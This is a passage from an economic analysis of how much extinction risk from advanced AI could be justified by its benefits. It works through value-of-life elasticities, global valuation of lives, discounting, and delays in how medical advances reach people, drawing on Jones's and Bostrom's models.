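Measurement error may make the elasticities too low. Random errors in recorded income pull an estimated elasticity towards zero, and the OECD notes that studies rarely report what their subjects earn, so analysts often use GDP per head instead. The estimates are noisy. Hammitt and Robinson mention two Chinese surveys, one with an elasticity of 0.06 to 0.2 and the other with about 1.4.

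Random error alone could turn a true elasticity of 2.17 into 0.52 only if about three quarters of the variation in recorded income were noise (own calculation: 1 − 0.52/2.17). Correcting for publication bias widens the gap, since it lowered Viscusi and Masterman's American estimate from 0.72 to 0.52. Kniesner and colleagues had records of individual workers and better data on fatal accidents, and their average elasticity was 1.44. This suggests that better data could close part of the gap but would still leave γ well below 2.

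Economic growth may also affect the value of life differently than income gaps between people alive at the same time do. When a whole country gets richer, its hospitals, safety standards and attitudes to danger change too. This would explain why Costa and Kahn found a higher elasticity than most comparisons of American workers. Growth over time also fits Jones's model better, since in that model AI makes everyone richer together.

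There is little evidence for a higher elasticity over time, though. Hammitt and Robinson found only the American and Taiwanese studies, and they caution that the high elasticities may partly reflect changing attitudes to risk rather than income. The OECD's estimate from changes within countries is higher than its other estimates (1.4 in the text and 1.6 in the table), but its confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 4.8. The OECD also finds that VSL estimates declined from 2009 to 2023 after adjusting for income and method. If growth raised the value of life much faster than income gaps do, those adjusted estimates should have risen.

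Another response is to replace γ with two parameters, one for how fast extra consumption loses its value and one for how much people dislike risk, as some utility functions do. People could then be cautious investors even if the value of their lives rose only slowly with income. Fixed commitments could have a similar effect, since someone with a large mortgage may fear losing a tenth of their income without placing an unusually high value on survival. Hammitt and Robinson cite research on how mortgages, health costs and retirement affect the link between income and the VSL.

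For AI, separating the two would mean taking the value of extra wealth from the VSL studies and separately estimating how averse people are to gambling with everyone's lives. The acceptable risk could then be low even with a γ below 1, but only if that aversion were strong enough to outweigh the enormous value the model would place on future wealth. Wage premiums and stock prices do not measure this aversion, because workers who take dangerous jobs and investors who buy shares are not risking everyone else's lives.

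## What changes when lives are valued globally instead of at US levels?

Jones uses a US value of life, but most of the people whom AI might enrich or kill live on much less than Americans do. Applying his model to everyone requires deciding whose lives count, how much each is worth, and whose consumption to compare that worth with. A US agency might count only Americans, or it might count everyone but assign lower values in poorer countries. It also matters whose consumption is used, because a year of life worth $60,000 equals six years of consumption for someone who lives on $10,000 a year, but a year and a half for an American who consumes $40,000.

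### When the value of a life cancels out

In Bostrom's now-or-never choice, the cutoff is 97 percent whether a year of life is worth $250,000 or $2,500, because the value multiplies both sides. In Jones's model, halving mortality alone justifies a 25 percent risk, and that figure is the same for a poor farmer as for an American.

Giving different people different values also leaves the cutoff unchanged if AI would extend everyone's remaining life by the same proportion. Otherwise, people whose years are valued more highly have more effect on the cutoff. Suppose AI would extend a rich person's remaining life from 40 years to 80 and a poor person's from 40 to 50. The cutoff is 38 percent if both people's years count equally and 46 percent if the rich person's years count four times as much (own calculations: 1 − 80/130 and 1 − 200/370).

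The value assigned to a life matters more when lives are compared with money or growth, as in decisions about safety spending or about an AI that makes people richer.

### The cutoffs on a quarter of American consumption

Suppose someone consumes $10,000 a year, a quarter of the American figure. If the income elasticity of the VSL is 1.0, a year of their life is worth $60,000, which is still six years of consumption. At an elasticity of 1.5, it is worth $30,000, or three years. Jones's utility function, with γ = 2 and calibrated to the American value, gives 7 × 0.25 − 1 = 0.75 years, or $7,500. Using the American value unchanged would give $240,000, or 24 years.

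For the value of 0.75, the calculation is:

- Without AI: 1.75/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 62.5
- With 10 percent growth: 1.75/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 79.2, for a cutoff of 21 percent
- With 10 percent growth and halved mortality: 1.75/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 108.0, for a cutoff of 42 percent

| How the person's life-year is valued | v(c) | Cutoff, 10% growth only | Cutoff, halved mortality only | Cutoff, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
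| American value | 24 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Elasticity of 1.0 | 6 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 3 | 8.7% | 26.5% | 32.2% |
| Jones's utility function | 0.75 | 21.1% | 29.1% | 42.1% |

The 4.9 and 29.0 percent are Jones's results for Americans, and the other entries are this report's calculations with his formula.

Nearly all of the rise comes from consumption. The cutoff for halved mortality alone stays between 25 and 29 percent, while the cutoff for growth alone rises from 1 to 21 percent. In Jones's function, American consumption brings the utility of a year of life close to its ceiling of 7. A quarter of that consumption gives a utility of only 3, so growth can still more than double it.

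v(c) should probably not fall below 1, as it does in the last row. Raising it to 1 would lower that row's cutoffs to 18 percent for growth alone and 40 percent with halved mortality (own calculations). Most measured elasticities for countries outside the United States are closer to 1.0 or 1.5, which give cutoffs only slightly higher than those for Americans.

The rows for elasticities of 1.0 and 1.5 have a different problem. At 10 percent growth, this person would reach today's American consumption in 14 years. If v(c) is 6 now and γ is 2, they would then value a year of life at 27 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Americans today (own calculation: 7 × 4 − 1). That makes sense only if growth raises the value of life much faster than income differences between people do. Log utility reduces this conflict. Under it, this person's v(c) is 4.6, and their cutoffs are 42 percent for growth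 alone and 63 percent with halved mortality, compared with 36 and 59 percent for Americans (own calculations). The choice of γ therefore affects the results more than the choice between American and global incomes.

The value of a life-year should be divided by the consumption of the people whose growth the model counts. Using another group's consumption can also produce large errors. For example, dividing the income-adjusted $60,000 by American consumption would give a v(c) of 1.5 and a cutoff of 14 percent for growth alone, instead of 5 percent (own calculation).

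A quarter of American consumption is probably a little high for the average person in the world. *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies* (Viscusi and Schoonover, 2024) estimates that adjusting the VSL for income at an elasticity of 1.0 lowers the worldwide value of preventing deaths by 81 percent, compared with using the US value everywhere. That puts average income at about 19 percent of the American level. The paper's average VSL falls less, from $12 million to $3.17 million, or 26 percent of the US value, probably because that average weights small and large countries equally. Both figures are for income, and Americans consume a large share of theirs, so the gap in consumption may be wider. At a fifth of American consumption, Jones's function gives cutoffs of 27 and 47 percent. The cutoffs barely change with an elasticity of 1.5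 and don't change at all with 1.0 (own calculations).

### Who would take the gamble?

Jones expects people in the poorest countries and people with low incomes in the United States to be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. He expects rich people and anyone very averse to risk to be much less willing.

In his simpler model, suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 2 percent annual risk of extinction. At γ = 2, Americans would never run it. People on a quarter of American consumption would run it for 12 years, accepting a total extinction risk of 22 percent, and stop when they consumed 86 percent of what Americans do now (own calculations). This difference depends on v(c) being lower for poorer people. With an elasticity of 1.0, rich and poor would make the same choice. There are too few good studies from poor countries to show which prediction is right.

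If the disagreement is real, it matters for international policy, because a country that runs a dangerous AI puts everyone else at risk. Chevalier's worry that others would speed up if the United States slowed down applies particularly to countries that gain more from immediate growth. She also points out that American spending to save American lives is not evidence of willingness to pay to save everyone's lives.

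Jones's later paper on safety spending doesn't specify who should pay. Chevalier finds it natural to assume that each government would spend in proportion to its GDP. This fits a value of life that rises in proportion to consumption (an elasticity of 1.0). A life is then worth the same number of years of consumption everywhere, and every country's best share is 15.8 percent of GDP, as in Jones's baseline. With an elasticity of 1.5, a country with a quarter of American consumption per person would want to spend only 8.3 percent. If the value of life fell as steeply as in Jones's earlier utility function, it would want to spend nothing (own calculations, with his baseline risk of 1 percent). Even though their people would die too, poorer countries would then be hard to persuade to sign a treaty that asked every country for the same share.

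### How US agencies have counted foreign lives

Climate policy is the best precedent, because a ton of carbon dioxide causes damage worldwide wherever it is emitted. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm from emitting one more ton. Deaths make up a large part of that harm, so analysts have had to decide whether to count foreign deaths and what value to give them.

The United States has changed its answer to the first of these questions several times. According to a timeline by the Institute for Policy Integrity, President Obama convened a group of agencies in 2009 to set a common value, and the group published its first estimates in 2010. Viscusi and Schoonover report that the EPA counted global damage under Obama, focused on damage to the United States under Trump, and returned to global damage under Biden. The Trump-era values applied from 2017 to 2020.

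In the Obama-era models, the United States suffered 7 to 10 percent of the damage, or 23 percent if damage was proportional to GDP, so counting only domestic harm removed 77 to 93 percent of the total (own calculation).

The legal case for counting only domestic effects is based on laws such as the Clean Air Act, whose stated purpose is to protect the nation's air and the health of its population. In a 1991 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that the EPA did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States. The main case for counting effects worldwide is practical. If every country ignored the harm it did to others, all would emit too much, and Americans would suffer from everyone else's emissions. The same reasoning applies to AI that could cause extinction, since no country can protect itself just by being careful at home.

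Viscusi and Schoonover propose that agencies report domestic and global figures separately. Krutilla, Shogren and colleagues recommend the same, but their group includes Viscusi, so this is not independent support. Reporting both figures shows how the choice affects the result, but an agency still has to decide which one to compare with the costs.

The second question is what value to give a foreign life. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) counted global damage and valued a statistical life in the United States at $10.05 million, in 2020 dollars. For other countries, it scaled this figure in proportion to income per head, adjusted for local prices. Changes in deaths from heat and cold made up the largest share of the damage in two of its three models. At the middle of its three discount rates, the EPA put the total harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in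 2020 at $193.

The result would have been higher with a uniform value. The EPA cites a 2022 study by Carleton and colleagues that estimated the harm from changes in death rates alone. The estimate was $15 to $65 per ton with income-adjusted values, depending on the scenario, and $46 to $144 with one global average VSL.

Most climate deaths occur in poor countries. Viscusi and Schoonover divide the world into four income groups. The poorest group accounts for about 63 percent of the additional deaths they report up to 2050, and the richest for about 10 percent. After adjusting for income at an elasticity of 1.0, the poorest group's deaths make up roughly 10 percent of the total value and the richest group's about 65 percent (own calculations from their figures).

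### Extinction is a different case

Extinction would kill everyone, so a model of extinction gives the same total whether it uses income-adjusted values or their global average. The EPA quotes its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, as saying that multiplying an average risk by an average VSL gives the exact total when everyone faces the same change in risk. In climate policy, by contrast, the choice between these two methods can triple the estimated harm from deaths.

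Valuing every life at the US level still makes a large difference, and so does leaving out people in other countries. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would prevent an expected 34,000 deaths in the United States and 800,000 worldwide. The table shows the value of that reduction.

| Whose lives count, and at what value | Value of the lower risk |
|---|---|
| Americans only, at $10 million | $0.34 trillion |
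| Everyone, with an elasticity of 1.0 | $1.5 trillion |
| Everyone, with a different elasticity for each income group | $2.2 trillion |
| Everyone, at $10 million | $8 trillion |

These are our own calculations, based on 340 million Americans and a world population of eight billion. The two income-adjusted rows use Viscusi and Schoonover's reductions of 81 and 73 percent. The 73 percent reduction assumes an income elasticity of 1.5 for the poorest quarter of the population, 1.2 for the next quarter and 0.5 for the richer half.

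A safety program that cost $1 trillion and achieved this reduction would fail a test that counted only Americans and pass the other three. Changing who is counted changes the program's value but might not change the risk cutoff. Americans would accept the same risk in exchange for AI's benefits even if only they were counted, because their chance of dying would be the same.

### Should every life have the same value?

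The simplest argument for a single VSL is that a poor person's death is as great a loss as a rich person's. With the values Viscusi and Masterman recommend, one American death counts as much as about 90 deaths in low-income countries (own calculation: $9.6 million ÷ $107,000). A government that used those values to choose between two equally expensive programs would save one American rather than 80 people in the poorest countries. The Common Dreams opinion article *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less* makes this objection to the EPA's method. In a student thesis, Shimberg notes that the EPA departed from earlier practice by adjusting the value of foreign lives for income, and defends a global average VSL on ethical, economic and practical grounds.

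The usual reply is that a VSL measures what people would give up for their own safety, not what they are worth. The EPA quotes its advisers' warning that using a value higher than a group would pay can lead to decisions that leave the group worse off. The first table shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose AI would bring 10 percent growth without longer lives, at a 3 percent risk of extinction. People who consume a quarter as much as Americans would accept that risk if they valued a year of life at three or six years of consumption. A planner who valued their lives at the American rate would reject it, because the highest acceptable risk would then be 1.3 percent.

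This reply works only when the people who gain safety also pay for it. If a rich country pays to reduce the risk, a poor person's small budget is no reason to value their life less. Viscusi and Schoonover answer that the right figure would then be what Americans would pay out of concern for foreigners, rather than what they would pay to protect themselves. But that amount only reflects Americans' actual generosity, and doesn't show how generous they should be.

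Income-adjusted values also rely on a questionable test. The EPA uses the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do pay. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so any compensation would have to come before the launch. Unless rich countries offered it, a policy could pass this test while imposing a risk on people who got nothing in return.

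Another option is to use equity weights, which keep each person's own trade-offs but give more weight to a dollar that goes to someone poorer. With log utility (γ = 1), a dollar is worth four times as much to someone on a quarter of American consumption. If that person's VSL is $2.5 million, the weighted value is $10 million, the same as an American's. With γ = 2, the dollar counts 16 times as much, so the weighted value is $40 million, four times the American's (own calculations).

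The second result seems strange because it combines an elasticity of 1.0 with a curvature that implies a much higher one. Jones's function avoids this mismatch. It values the poorer person's year at $7,500, or $120,000 after weighting, which is half the American's $240,000 (own calculation). The poorer person's year still counts for less because the function treats a year with little consumption as worse. Critics of income-adjusted values might find this no more acceptable, especially since the function rates living on less than a seventh of American consumption as worse than death.

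Jones's planner adds up utilities, which has the same effect as using equity weights. In a world where half the people consume as much as Americans and half consume a quarter as much, his function gives a cutoff of 13 percent for growth alone and 35 percent with halved mortality. Converting everyone's gains and losses into unweighted dollars lowers these cutoffs to 6 and 30 percent (own calculations), close to those for Americans alone. The poorer half then hardly affects the decision, because their gains and losses convert into so few dollars.

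Equity weights therefore favor taking more risk in this case, while a uniform American VSL favors taking less. Someone who wants to treat poor people fairly could support either approach. They conflict because poor people have both lives to lose and a great deal to gain from growth. Equity weights apply to both the lives and the gains, but they require someone to choose γ. For a person on a hundredth of American consumption, a dollar counts 100 times as much at γ = 1 and 10,000 times as much at γ = 2.

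### Priority to the worse off

Policy analysts often give extra weight to helping the worse off, even when the benefit is no larger. Bostrom illustrates this view with a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A $100 bill might help that person as much as it would help a poor person, but on this view the poor person still has the stronger claim to it. Bostrom doesn't argue for the view, but he concludes that anyone who holds it has a reason to favor an earlier launch, since badly off people have less to lose and more to gain.

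Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this doesn't make up for their shorter lives, so it doesn't give them a reason to prefer a later launch. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference in age makes the gap in average remaining years much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

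A ten-year gap in remaining life expectancy has only a modest effect on the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8.3 years for people with 35 years left to live and 10.3 years for people with 45 (own calculations with Bostrom's basic formula). Any large change in the date would have to come from poverty or illness.

Bostrom also identifies the worse off by how they would fare without superintelligence. If the launch went wrong, today's children, including those in poor countries, would have the shortest lives. Someone who gives priority to those who end up worst off, rather than those who are worst off beforehand, would therefore have a reason to wait for the risk to fall. The argument for speed also requires that the poor receive the new treatments soon enough to benefit from them.

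## How should life-years gained in the future be discounted?

Waiting for safer AI delays its benefits, and a discount rate gives later benefits less weight. Health economists have argued since the 1980s about whether to discount years of life the way they discount dollars. In models of AI risk, this choice can change the acceptable risk by more than 50 percentage points.

### The Keeler–Cretin paradox

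Suppose a program costs $1 million and saves ten lives, or $100,000 per life. At a discount rate of 3 percent, delaying it by a year reduces the present value of its cost to $970,874, the amount that would grow to $1 million by then. An analyst who doesn't discount lives still counts ten of them, so the cost per life falls to $97,087. A ten-year delay lowers it to $74,409 and a hundred-year delay to $5,203 (own calculations). Because a longer delay always lowers the cost per life, an analyst using this method would postpone the program forever.

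Keeler and Cretin showed in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983) that if analysts discount costs but not benefits, delaying a program always looks like an improvement, provided that the ability to produce the benefits does not diminish too quickly. Discounting both at the same rate solves this problem. At 3 percent, ten lives saved next year count as 9.71 lives today, and a program that costs $100,000 per life has the same cost per life whenever it starts.

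*Discounting in Economic Evaluations* (Attema, Brouwer and Claxton, 2018) describes a second argument for equal rates, from Weinstein and Stason. They argue that two programs that differ only in their timing should have the same priority, and that unequal rates would favor one of them. But this assumes that the value of health stays the same over time.

Attema and colleagues doubt that either argument matters much for funding decisions. British guidelines discounted costs at 6 percent and health at 1.5 percent until 2004, the year the Netherlands adopted unequal rates. Neither country postponed treatments forever. This is unsurprising, since a health service mostly chooses among treatments for this year's patients and can rarely save its budget for later ones.

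### When health gets a lower rate than money

If the value of a life-year rises with income, a year gained later is worth more money than one gained now. A cost-benefit analysis can include this rise in the price it puts on each year. An analysis that counts QALYs puts no price on them, so Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis*, accept a lower discount rate for health instead. If the discount rate for money is 3.5 percent and the value of a QALY rises by 2 percent a year, the discount rate for QALYs should be about 1.5 percent.

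Unequal discount rates do not necessarily favor delaying a program forever. Suppose each life in the first example is worth $10 million, and that value rises by 2 percent a year. Starting now gives a net benefit of $99 million. Starting next year gives $102 million − $1 million = $101 million, which is worth $98.1 million today. Waiting still lowers the cost per discounted life, but it also lowers the net benefit by almost $1 million. Delay would increase the net benefit only if the value of a life rose by nearly 3 percent a year (own calculations). Much of the paradox therefore comes from judging programs by cost per discounted life instead of net benefit.

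Claxton, Asaria and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies*, derive the discount rate for health from the public budget instead. A government that doesn't spend money on health now could reduce its debt and buy more health later, so they set the rate at the government's borrowing rate minus the growth in the cost of producing one more QALY. If the government borrows at 3 percent and that cost grows by 1 percent a year, the rate for health is 2 percent. *Budget allocation and the revealed social rate of time preference for health* reaches the same formula, which leaves out growth in what people would pay for health.

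Even so, Claxton and colleagues advise against using two discount rates. They prefer that analysts report costs and health effects year by year and state openly how they expect values to change.

Official guidelines mostly discount costs and health at the same rate. When Attema and colleagues reviewed national guidelines in 2018, Britain used 3.5 percent for both, while the Netherlands used 4 percent for costs and 1.5 percent for health. In the United States, HHS calculates its 2026 values of a life-year using discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

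None of these rates would suit an economy that grew much faster because of AI. A discount rate for money is usually pure time preference plus the consumption curvature (γ) times the growth rate. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, the rate is 20 percent a year before any pure time preference, so a dollar in ten years would be worth 0.14 of a dollar now. But in Jones's formula, the dollar value of a life-year would have risen 8.2-fold by then. Together, these changes make a life-year in ten years worth 1.1 times as much as one now, because people would be living better (own calculations). An analyst who applied the 20 percent rate without raising the value of a life-year would give that later year about an eighth of its proper weight. Jones and Bostrom avoid this mistake by discounting well-being directly.

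### Would the paradox postpone AI forever?

Neither Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* nor Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions the paradox, so this application of it to AI is the report's own.

In Keeler and Cretin's problem, the program can save about as many lives later as it can now. Bostrom's model counts only people now alive, and 2.5 percent of them die each year. If launching cost only money, that death rate would not quite prevent the paradox, because money loses 3 percent of its present value each year, so the cost per survivor would still fall slightly with each year of delay (own calculation). But launching instead risks the same people's lives, and Bostrom applies the same discount rate to the years they might lose and the years they might gain. His formula therefore gives a best wait of 9.4 years even with no discounting, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls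 by 10 percent a year.

Much longer delays become attractive if people stop dying while they wait. Suppose ordinary medicine had already given everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and superintelligence would only make life twice as good. With the same risk, the best delay would be 47 years without discounting and 14 years at a 3 percent discount rate (own calculations with Bostrom's formula).

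Counting future generations also makes long delays attractive, because new people replace those who die. Humanity then loses one year of AI's benefits for each year of delay, while a safer launch protects every later year. Suppose humanity could last another million years and AI would make each year twice as good. A planner who didn't discount would wait about 110 years, until the risk was about 1 in 210,000. If the future had no end, the planner would never launch, which closely resembles Keeler and Cretin's result.

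The 110-year figure is based on the assumptions that safety research keeps making progress and that nothing else threatens humanity. Over an infinite time horizon with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the best wait would be about 44 years (own calculations).

Bostrom describes another way delay could become endless. People discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future, so when the launch date arrived, they might postpone it, and do the same at each new date. Decision-makers who are neither very old nor very sick may also prefer to wait decades, and their successors may have the same preference. Bostrom thinks competition among developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body.

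### How discounting changes Bostrom's cutoff

With pure time preference, the cutoff for launching now instead of never becomes

1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ)

At a rate of 3 percent, this is 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or 44 percent, compared with 97 percent when future years count fully.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Discounted years without AI | Discounted years with AI | Cutoff for 1,400 years instead of 40 | Cutoff for 60 years instead of 40 |
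|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 21% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 11% |

The third column is for a life of 1,400 years. The entries with discounting are own calculations.

At a discount rate of 3 percent, an endless life would be worth only 33 years of today's life, so no gain in lifespan could raise the cutoff above 45 percent. A life of 200 years would already raise it to 36 percent (own calculations). Someone who discounts at this rate therefore has little need to know whether AI could extend life to 200 years, to 1,400 or without limit.

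There is no agreed discount rate. Bostrom argues that the rate shouldn't reflect the chance of dying before enjoying later years, because his model already includes mortality. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments that found an average personal discount rate of about 33 percent a year, whereas economy-wide models usually use about 5 percent. At 33 percent, Bostrom's cutoff would be only 7 percent (own calculation). I would not put much weight on the experimental figure, since people may prefer an immediate payment partly because they doubt a later one will arrive.

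Attema and colleagues report a moral argument that the discount rate should be zero because discounting discriminates against future generations. This argument has little force in Bostrom's model, which compares earlier and later years in the lives of people who already exist. A person may still regret having given their own later years so little weight.

### Why a better life can reverse the effect

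Discounting affects the best launch date much less than it affects the now-or-never cutoff. Whether it moves the date earlier or later depends on how good life would be after launch. The table is for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Discount rate | Best wait, same quality of life | Best wait, life twice as good | Best wait, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
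| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

These waits are own calculations from Bostrom's formulas.

A higher discount rate can favor a later or an earlier AI launch, depending on how much better life would be afterward. A failed launch would kill everyone. People who discount the future more heavily care more about putting off that danger, but they also want improvements to start sooner. If life after the launch is no better than before, waiting delays no improvement, so a higher discount rate favors a later launch. If life afterward is much better, waiting also delays that improvement, and a higher rate favors an earlier launch.

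Bostrom describes this reversal without saying where it begins. In his formula, it begins when life after the launch is better by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁) / r

where r is the rate at which the risk declines. With his mortality rates and the 10 percent progress in the table, the factor is 1 + 0.0243/0.1054, or 1.23 (own calculation). If safety progress is only 1 percent a year, life would have to be about 3.4 times as good, because a longer wait then does little to make the launch safer.

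### Why less discounting raises Jones's cutoff

In Jones's formula, the net discount rate is ρ − b + m, so births (b) offset part of the discounting. To test the effect of giving future generations more weight, he lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent and considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately.

| Consumption curvature (γ) | Same mortality, usual discounting | Same mortality, less discounting | Halved mortality, usual discounting | Halved mortality, less discounting |
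|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

With less discounting and γ = 2, the calculation is:

- Without AI: 7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255 = 1,272.7 − 39.2 = 1,233.5
- With AI, same mortality: 7/0.0055 = 1,272.7, for a cutoff of 3.1 percent
- With AI, halved mortality: 7/0.0005 = 14,000, for a cutoff of 91.2 percent

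If AI does not lengthen lives, the cutoff falls because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. AI would get them there sooner, but extinction would take away every later generation's whole life. The more those generations count, the less sense it makes to risk their lives to reach the ceiling sooner.

In Jones's model, AI permanently halves mortality. Each person lives twice as long, but total welfare rises more than elevenfold, mostly because the population grows half a percentage point faster a year forever. After 500 years, the population would be about 12 times as large as without AI (own calculation).

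Jones argues that the large cutoffs don't depend on this extra growth, but his undiscounted example with a fixed number of births justifies a risk of at most 50 percent, far below 91 percent. With fixed births, initial mortality of 1 percent and no gain in consumption, halving mortality would justify a risk of 17 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent, 33 percent at 0.5 percent and 48 percent at 0.05 percent, and never more than 50 percent however low the rate (own calculations).

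The 91 percent cutoff also depends on mortality never falling without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality in 50 years anyway, the cutoff would be only 22 percent in Jones's low-discount case and 21 percent with his usual discounting (own calculations, for infinite consumption and γ = 2). AI would then bring forward the medical gains too, and its lasting effect would be a larger population, because fewer people would have died during those 50 years.

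### Extinction risk as a source of impatience

Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* separates two reasons to discount the future, the risk that an individual dies and the risk that humanity dies out. Both risks have the same effect for someone who cares only about themselves. For someone who also cares about descendants, births can make up for individual deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction.

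Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of dying in a given year, and humanity has a separate 1 percent chance of going extinct. With no other reason to discount, a selfish person weights a year of consumption 50 years from now at 37 percent of a year today, and a family that stays the same size weights it at 61 percent. Without the extinction risk, these figures would be 61 and 100 percent (own calculations). Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which a child only partly replaces a parent because it carries about half of the parent's genes.

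They conclude that people who recognize a greater danger of extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. This exception covers many of the decisions that matter for AI, since people who pay for safety research presumably expect it to work.

The argument is stronger for a risk that recurs every year than for a one-time risk, such as a single launch. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and halving the risk adds another 100. At 2 percent, halving the risk adds only 50 (own calculations). Halving a one-time risk always saves more lives when the risk is larger. The paper is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence that people who fear extinction plan less for the future.

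Jones's low-discount result is sensitive to the risk of extinction from other causes. Adding a yearly risk of 0.1 percent to the discount rate would lower his 91 percent cutoff to 78 percent, and adding 0.5 percent would lower it to 50 percent (own calculations). The discount rate should not include the risk from launching AI, because the cutoff already accounts for it.

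## When would AI's medical advances reach people, and whom would they reach?

In Jones's formula, mortality falls on the day society adopts AI, and in Bostrom's, it falls on the day superintelligence launches. Both models assume that everyone who survives that day benefits immediately, regardless of age or location. Real medicines take years to invent, test, manufacture and distribute, and many people die before receiving them.

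### From discovery to wide use

The table divides the delay into stages and gives a typical length for each, based on past drugs.

| Stage | Past length | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No typical length | Varies too much between treatments |
| Trials and approval | About 10 years | New drugs, counted from the patent application |
| Manufacture at scale | About 2 years | Lenacapavir, an HIV drug, from licensing generic makers to their first delivery |
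| Spread between countries | 2 years in rich countries, 9 in poor ones | Time until a quarter of new drugs were on sale |
| Spread within countries | Decades | HIV treatment, which reaches 78 percent of people with the virus after more than 25 years |

The access lag is the time between a treatment's first availability anywhere and its wide use in a given population. The lag needed in the models is longer because it starts when the AI launches and includes discovery and trials.

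The figures for approval and for spread between countries come from *Patents and the global diffusion of new drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016), which tracked 642 drugs in 76 countries from 1983 to 2002. Companies apply for patents early, so the ten years include laboratory work as well as trials. A very effective treatment could get through development and approval much faster, as the Covid vaccines did.

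The cholesterol drug lovastatin went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its approval in the United States. Such a delay was not unusual. Cockburn and colleagues estimate that ten years after a drug's first launch, it was on sale in 41 percent of countries on average, and that after 20 years the share was still below half. Some of these gaps did little harm, because the disease was rare in a country or a better drug had replaced the new one. More important drugs spread further. More than half of those that US regulators reviewed as a priority eventually reached over 25 countries, though poor countries still waited longer than rich ones. A treatment for aging would be useful everywhere, so the priority drugs are probably the better guide to how it would spread.

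A drug counts as launched in a country once a product containing it appears there, even if few patients can get it. Antiretroviral drugs, which keep HIV under control, reached people in rich countries in the late 1990s. allAfrica's *In Eswatini, an HIV Breakthrough Delivered* reports that most people in sub-Saharan Africa could not get them for nearly another decade, and that millions died because they couldn't afford them. Worldwide AIDS deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004, according to Hindustan Times' *New HIV infections, AIDS deaths hit 30-yr low*. They fell to 1.3 million in 2010 and 570,000 in 2025.

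IBTimes UK's *'The Science Has Done Its Part'* (2026) reports that 8.9 million of the 41 million people with HIV were not on treatment at the end of 2025. UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV, says in its annual review, *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), that treatment services are expanding "slowly and unevenly."

### A fast case

Lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, prevents nearly all HIV infections. Its maker, Gilead, began planning supply for poorer countries in 2022, before the final trials had results. In October 2024, eight months before US approval, it gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licenses to supply 120 countries. Eswatini and Zambia received their first doses in November 2025, about five months after approval. The Global Fund, an international partnership that finances programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, paid for some of the supply.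 According to its *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026), lenacapavir is the first HIV prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia in 2026 (Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026).

The number of people reached has grown quickly from a very low base:

- End of June 2026: more than 50,000 people in nine African countries
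- Late July 2026: about 60,000 in Africa, including 31,297 in South Africa
- End of November 2026: more than 189,000 in nine countries

The first and last counts are from IBTimes UK, and the July count is from Mail & Guardian's *#Aids2026* (2026). The counts include everyone who has had a first dose. In some countries, up to 85 percent of users have returned on time for their second dose. If 15 percent of the remaining users dropped out at each appointment, about half would still be protected after two years (own calculation: 0.85⁴ = 0.52).

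Supply and money seem to limit the roll-out more than demand does. In South Africa, 98.5 percent of people offered the injection or daily pills chose the injection, but only about 8 percent of public clinics offered it. The United States and the Global Fund aim to reach 3 million people by 2028. Doctors Without Borders criticizes the latest increase in that target, of one million people, as a tiny fraction of what is needed (Reuters, *Global Fund expands commitment to improve access to HIV drug*, 2026).

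Generic versions of lenacapavir should cost about $55 per person, but international HIV funding fell by 18 percent in 2025. In the countries that report data, about 446,000 fewer people received HIV-prevention pills that year than the year before. That drop is more than twice the number of people who had received lenacapavir by the end of November 2026.

The health benefits will take longer still. South Africa already has lenacapavir, which is nearly perfect at preventing HIV, but it had about 134,000 new infections in 2025. Researchers at Wits University in Johannesburg estimate that giving the drug to one to two million people a year could roughly halve that number, to about 65,000, by 2043.

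### Adding the lag to Bostrom's rule

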